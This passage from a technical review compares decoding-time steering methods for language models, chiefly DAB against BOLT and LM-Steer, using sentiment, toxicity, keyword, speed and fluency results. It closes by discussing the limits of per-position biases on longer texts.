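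Keyword2Text also raises the probability of words with similar vectors, but it steers towards the same keywords until they appear. DAB can use a different guide for each position and revise it based on the complete draft.

Pynadath and Zhang tested positive sentiment with the same kind of openings. The first three columns give the average probability of positive sentiment under different classifiers, and the fourth gives a classifier's estimate of grammaticality. LM-Steer uses labelled text to learn one transformation of the model's word vectors, which it applies at every step.

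| Method | Guiding classifier | Outside classifier, Yelp reviews | Outside classifier, film reviews | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 15.9 |
| MuCola | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 34.8 |
| BOLT | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 9.9 |
| LM-Steer | – | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 72.2 |
| DAB | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 11.8 |

DAB had much better control than BOLT, but its text was slightly less fluent. The result for film reviews is the most convincing, because the guiding classifier was trained on Yelp reviews. But DAB also keeps the best of 20 drafts, much as PPLM's reranking kept the best of ten texts. A comparison with the best of 20 unsteered texts would show how much the guide words contribute. There were also no human ratings of the results.

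DAB's average maximum toxicity was 0.21, compared with 0.26 for BOLT, but both methods had a toxicity probability of 6.8%. In the keyword task, both included a required word in 99% of texts, and DAB's perplexity was 23.4, compared with 32.0 for BOLT. Pynadath and Zhang also measured whether the keywords contributed to the meaning by comparing each text with reference sentences written by GPT-4o. The two methods scored almost the same, 0.830 and 0.829.

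DAB writes drafts faster than BOLT but takes about as long to produce a finished text. It wrote 23.2 tokens per second, compared with 9.5 for BOLT, counting the tokens in every draft. DAB is faster because it calculates its gradients by working backwards through only the classifier, while BOLT also has to work backwards through the language model's entire draft. Pynadath and Zhang used the time saved to run about twice as many drafts with DAB. At 20 drafts per text, DAB's speed comes to about 1.2 tokens of finished text per second.

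### What a bias for each context adds

No experiment compared BOLT or DAB with a fixed vector on the same task. LM-Steer is the tested method closest to a fixed vector because it learns one adjustment for all texts, although the effect on each word still depends on the context. It matched DAB's score on the Yelp classifier, but 12% of its three-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.4% for DAB. One of its texts begins "The horseman delivers a stunningly beautiful, wonderfully lyrical, beautifully tender" and continues with similar adjectives. From the same opening, DAB wrote "The horse is also a very good and reliable companion". Setting the biases separately for each draft therefore seems to make the text positive without constant praise.

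The fine-tuning results for length suggest the same thing. Fine-tuning, which lets the model respond differently in each context, halved the length of Llama's answers, while the fixed vector shortened them by 8%, though fine-tuning used a different reward.

BOLT and DAB give more control than a fixed vector, but they have to start again for every text. They also need access to the model's internals and a classifier that uses the same word vectors as the language model, so switching to another model usually means training another classifier. Users can store a fixed vector and apply it to any number of texts with almost no extra computation. Because so few of its entries matter, a short map in the logit_bias setting might reproduce most of its effect.

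Both methods also have a problem with longer texts, because their biases belong to numbered positions. If an early word changes, a bias meant for the seventh word may apply to a different part of the sentence. The tests used GPT-2 Large and texts of at most 50 tokens, while Llama's solutions averaged more than 900. Nobody has shown that repeated drafts would work at that length, or be worth the time on a current model that can follow a written instruction.
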